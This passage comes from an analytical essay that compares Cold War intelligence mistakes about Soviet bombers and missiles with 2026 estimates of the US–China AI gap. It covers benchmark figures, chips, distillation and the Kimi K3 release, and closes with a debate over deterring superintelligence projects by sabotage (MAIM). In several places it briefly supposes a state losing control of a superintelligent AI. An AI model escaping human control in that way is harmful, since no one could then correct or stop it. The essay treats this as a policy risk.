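Other people have published figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing office, published one for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Most of the others came after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the figure from Britain's AI Security Institute, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the one from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave his in *On Kimi K3*. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* describes a paper by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American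 Enterprise Institute. The heads of national security policy at OpenAI and Anthropic gave their estimates on a Stanford podcast, Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The two latest figures are in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

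| Who made the estimate | Date in 2026 | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6 percent in performance, down from 9 percent in May |
| UK AI Security Institute | By July | 4–7 months (open models), down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | July | At least 4 months, probably about 6 (Kimi K3) |
| Fedasiuk | After K3's release | "Caught up" |
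| OpenAI's policy head | Summer | About 6 months |
| Anthropic's policy head | Summer | 6–9 months |
| China Daily | October | About 3 percent |
| Ahmed | November | Could grow to 9 months |

Most of the estimates in months fall between four and nine, a much narrower range than the Soviet missile forecasts of 1960. Part of the remaining disagreement is about units. If a Chinese model scores d points below the best American one, and the best American score rises by g points a month, the lag in months is roughly

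L = d / g

Suppose the Chinese model is 16 points behind and American scores rise by 2 points a month, so the lag is 8 months. A year later the model is 24 points behind, but American scores now rise by 4 points a month, so the lag is 6 months. The lag has shrunk by a quarter even though the difference in scores has grown by half. These numbers are invented, but Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3, writing that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

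Percentages can mislead too. A model that answers 89 percent of questions correctly scores about 6 percent lower than one that answers 95 percent correctly, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

### A limit on chips

In 1949 American analysts thought a shortage of uranium would delay the Soviet bomb, and they had dismissed evidence from Bitterfeld that the Soviets had more uranium than they assumed. The comparable scarce input for AI is chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said on a podcast that a developer can steal the recipe for a model but "you still need a kitchen", and that the leaders of China's top laboratories complain about their lack of compute.

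The chip limit is better founded than the uranium limit was, because few places can make advanced chips, whereas uranium lay in many places where nobody had looked. Chhabra also noted that Chinese developers had trouble meeting demand for their newest models, as would happen in a real shortage.

Analysts could still repeat the mistake of using a shortage to predict a date. A shortage of chips, like the supposed Soviet shortage of uranium ore, limits quantity more than timing. It restricts how many customers a laboratory can serve, or how many copies of a model it can run, but does less to delay the first model of a given quality.

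A country's chip supply is also a less reliable guide to its AI results than its plutonium supply is to its bombs, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms with part of R1's success. Colin Kahl, the podcast's host, mentioned smuggled Nvidia chips and the remote use of data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Chhabra thinks the American lead could be about 18 months without it, so by his figures distillation shortens the lead by 9 to 12 months. His company sells the models that he says Chinese developers copy, and it wants the government to act, so an independent estimate would be more convincing.

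This error is therefore likely to recur. Analysts would have reason to suspect they had made it if a Chinese model were better than its developer's known chips should allow. Analysts in 1947 explained away a similar mismatch over uranium.

### A timetable borrowed from home

Saying that China is six months behind suggests that it is following the American timetable, and that in six months Chinese laboratories will have what American ones have now. In 1947, analysts used the same reasoning to predict when the Soviets would have their first bomb. They were wrong about the starting point rather than the interval.

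Today's analysts can establish the starting point much better, because they can test a released model. Their estimate of the interval is weaker. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen if American companies slowed down to work on safety, and separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, spying and help from American models.

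If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, a pause in American progress would leave them with no better model to learn from, and they would slow down soon after catching up. If they mostly rely on their own work, they would overtake the Americans. A steady six-month lag is consistent with both, so officials can't use it to predict which would happen.

Americans may also mirror-image by assuming that China's goal is the same as Silicon Valley's. The leading American laboratories openly aim for general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. But Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports agree Chinese experts see a more gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

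### Model releases and air displays

At the Moscow air display of 1955, American observers probably counted the same ten bombers several times. The release of a new model can mislead in a similar way. Moonshot's K3, released on 16 July 2026, beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. In a broader ranking, it placed above a model that was Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after K3's release.

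The correction came within eleven days, when UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, found that K3 was significantly worse than the newest American models at hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Mowshowitz added that Moonshot had reported all its scores at maximum effort, a setting at which K3 typically used much more computing power than its American rivals in similar tests.

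The mistaken belief in a bomber gap lasted for years partly because no American could take a Soviet Bison bomber apart. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its K3 model, which would let anyone examine it. Analysts will probably still misread a rival's displays, but they will probably correct their mistakes within weeks rather than years.

A display can also understate a rival's abilities, because laboratories keep some of their best models to themselves. Anthropic, for example, at first held back Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. The real gap between two rivals could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models.

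Governments might also show off AI that outsiders can't test. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fairly easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something impossible. Such a deception is much more plausible for a secret military system than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### From capacity to intention

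In 1957 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles within a few years, and politicians treated the figure as a Soviet plan. This error is easier to make with chips, because a data center has many more uses than a missile factory. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service.

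Analysts could also repeat the Soviet inference that the Space Shuttle had a hidden purpose because it made little economic sense. Chinese companies spend heavily on models and then give them away. Kahl asked his guests how such companies could stay in business. Sasha Baker of OpenAI gave ordinary commercial explanations, such as attracting customers to a company's cloud services, though she also saw a strategy for winning market share. Chhabra saw a familiar Chinese policy of subsidizing an industry until foreign competitors fail. Either may be right, but the lack of profit does not show which, since American companies also sell some things at a loss.

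A good model is not a military capability either. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* quotes Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, who thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use faster. A three-month lead in models could then be worth little. Abbot Smith's distinction between gross and net capability applies too.

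### Who gains from the number

The US Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy gained from low ones. An American AI company can gain from both high and low estimates of China's AI. It wants customers to think it is far ahead, but it may want the government to think China is close behind. After DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the model in arguing for government action.

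Officials have a stake too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly cited the K3 results as proof of American leadership. China's state press has the opposite interest and reports a gap of only 3 percent.

So far these interests do not seem to have affected the estimates much. OpenAI's estimate of about six months and Anthropic's of six to nine are close to those of Mowshowitz and the British institute, who have less to gain. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because all four estimates rely partly on the same public tests and releases. The companies' interests are easier to see in the conclusions they draw from the gap. Chhabra presents the closeness of Chinese models as a reason to stop distillation, and the remaining gap as a sign that export controls work.

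### Secret evidence and late corrections

Many analysts and nearly all of Congress never saw the U-2 photographs that could have corrected the bomber and missile estimates. Anyone can now buy satellite images of a data center or download a Chinese model, so lack of access to evidence is a much smaller problem. It remains a problem for the models that a laboratory keeps to itself, which may be the most important ones.

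Some tests of AI models are also secret. CAISI found some of the largest gaps between DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on two tests that it had not published. A commenter quoted in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* took this to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, but noted a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. Testers have good reason to keep questions secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look better than it is. The K3 assessment was an improvement because a second government, Britain's, took part, but Britain is a close American ally and China would hardly consider it neutral.

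Corrections now come faster, but they may not change much. Correcting the missile gap estimate had little effect on the Minuteman program. Companies build data centers to serve customers as well as to stay ahead of China, so they had little reason to stop when K3 proved weaker than it first looked.

Underestimating a rival could be a worse problem with AI than it was in the Cold War. Satellites could find a Soviet missile complex before it was ready, but a laboratory might train a much better model in a few months and use it only for its own research. Officials who had underrated the laboratory could learn of their mistake too late to respond.

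### Two opposite warnings

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has feared that exaggerated claims about Chinese AI could lead to another bomber gap or missile gap. He was still challenging talk of an "AI arms race" in a 2025 interview for CNAS's *Scaling Laws*. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dismissed some warnings of an "AI gap", pointing to American and allied dominance in chips, research and talent. The American lead was real, but anyone who took it as a reason not to watch China closely would have been unprepared for DeepSeek's R1 model.

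Other writers worry more about doing too little. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly all the forecasters had expected too little of AI. Company leaders, whom skeptics might suspect of exaggerating, had been only slightly too optimistic. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that the government should prepare for a crisis caused by AI.

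These warnings conflict less than they seem to, because Todd measured how fast AI as a whole improves, while Shanahan is concerned with how one country compares with another. If AI improves faster than expected in both the United States and China, the gap between them may stay the same. An official could therefore underestimate how fast AI is improving while overestimating how China compares with the United States.

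Planning for the worst is sensible when the preparations are useful even if the worst does not happen. Better security at AI laboratories, for example, would protect against theft whether China is two weeks or nine months behind. Planning for the worst is much more dangerous when the plan is to attack.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will threaten to attack rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overpower all the others, and a country that lost control of one would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore disable a project that came too close, by covertly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, by destroying its data centers. If every government expects this, none will attempt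 such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would strike first, before its rival had finished. It would have to know when the rival was getting close. Arnold has four objections on this point:

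- Chips, compute and data centers are the easiest things to observe, but they are poor measures of progress. New algorithms may matter as much, as R1 suggested.
- Progress may come in sudden bursts, so a rival could succeed before anyone had gathered and understood the evidence.
- Development is spread over many laboratories and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, and Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate.
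- Spying can itself make a crisis worse. The same spies can steal a rival's methods, and a government that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to make its program look less advanced than it is.

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI sites would work, even with good intelligence. Neither country could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and a government that expected to finish first might hope that its new AI would protect it. They also see no obvious threshold for an attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The Modern War Institute adds that superintelligence would probably leave nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

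Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments already spy on each other's laboratories and prepare cyberattacks. They argue that it would be safer to agree on what would provoke an attack, begin with mild sabotage as a warning, and build up inspections over time. They also propose a threshold called intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Most projections, they write, allow months or years between that point and superintelligence.

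They are right that much of the danger does not come from MAIM. But their threshold would be hard to see, because a laboratory in which AI does all of the research could occupy the same building and draw the same power as one in which it does most of it. The chance of detection also depends heavily on the time available. If spies have a 30 percent chance of noticing the change in any month, the chance that they miss it for a whole year is about 1 percent (0.7^12). If the rival needs only three months, the chance that they miss it is 34 percent (0.7^3).

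False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the rival is really making a bid for superintelligence. The monitors would detect 80 percent of real bids, but they also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30

About seven alarms in ten would be false. The false alarms before the first Soviet atomic test did little harm, because the Air Force responded only by checking the samples and collecting more of them. Hendrycks and Khoja's graduated warnings would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but even mild sabotage in response to one would be a hostile act.

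| Error | Soviet missiles in 1960 | AI, if states rely on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the rival is not racing | The United States buys missiles it does not need, and the Soviets may build more in response | A state attacks a harmless project, and its rival may retaliate |
| Miss: the rival is racing | The United States has less time to catch up, but its bombers in the air and its submarines can still retaliate | The rival may gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of its AI, before anyone acts |

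In 1960 the response to an alarm was to build weapons, which was wasteful but left time to discover the mistake. Sabotaging a rival's AI leaves much less time. It is harder to say how much worse it would be to miss a real threat, because that depends on whether superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with better results in some fields than in others. If he is right, missing a threat would do less harm than Hendrycks and his colleagues fear, and there would be less reason to risk a false alarm.

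Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also continue its own research, watch China's closely and make American society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience. Like missile submarines in 1960, resilience is attractive because a country that can survive a surprise does not need perfect intelligence.

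Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing American AI facilities, which would make it harder for Chinese analysts to see what the United States was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. Soviet secrecy about missiles caused panic among Americans in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union had almost no missiles.
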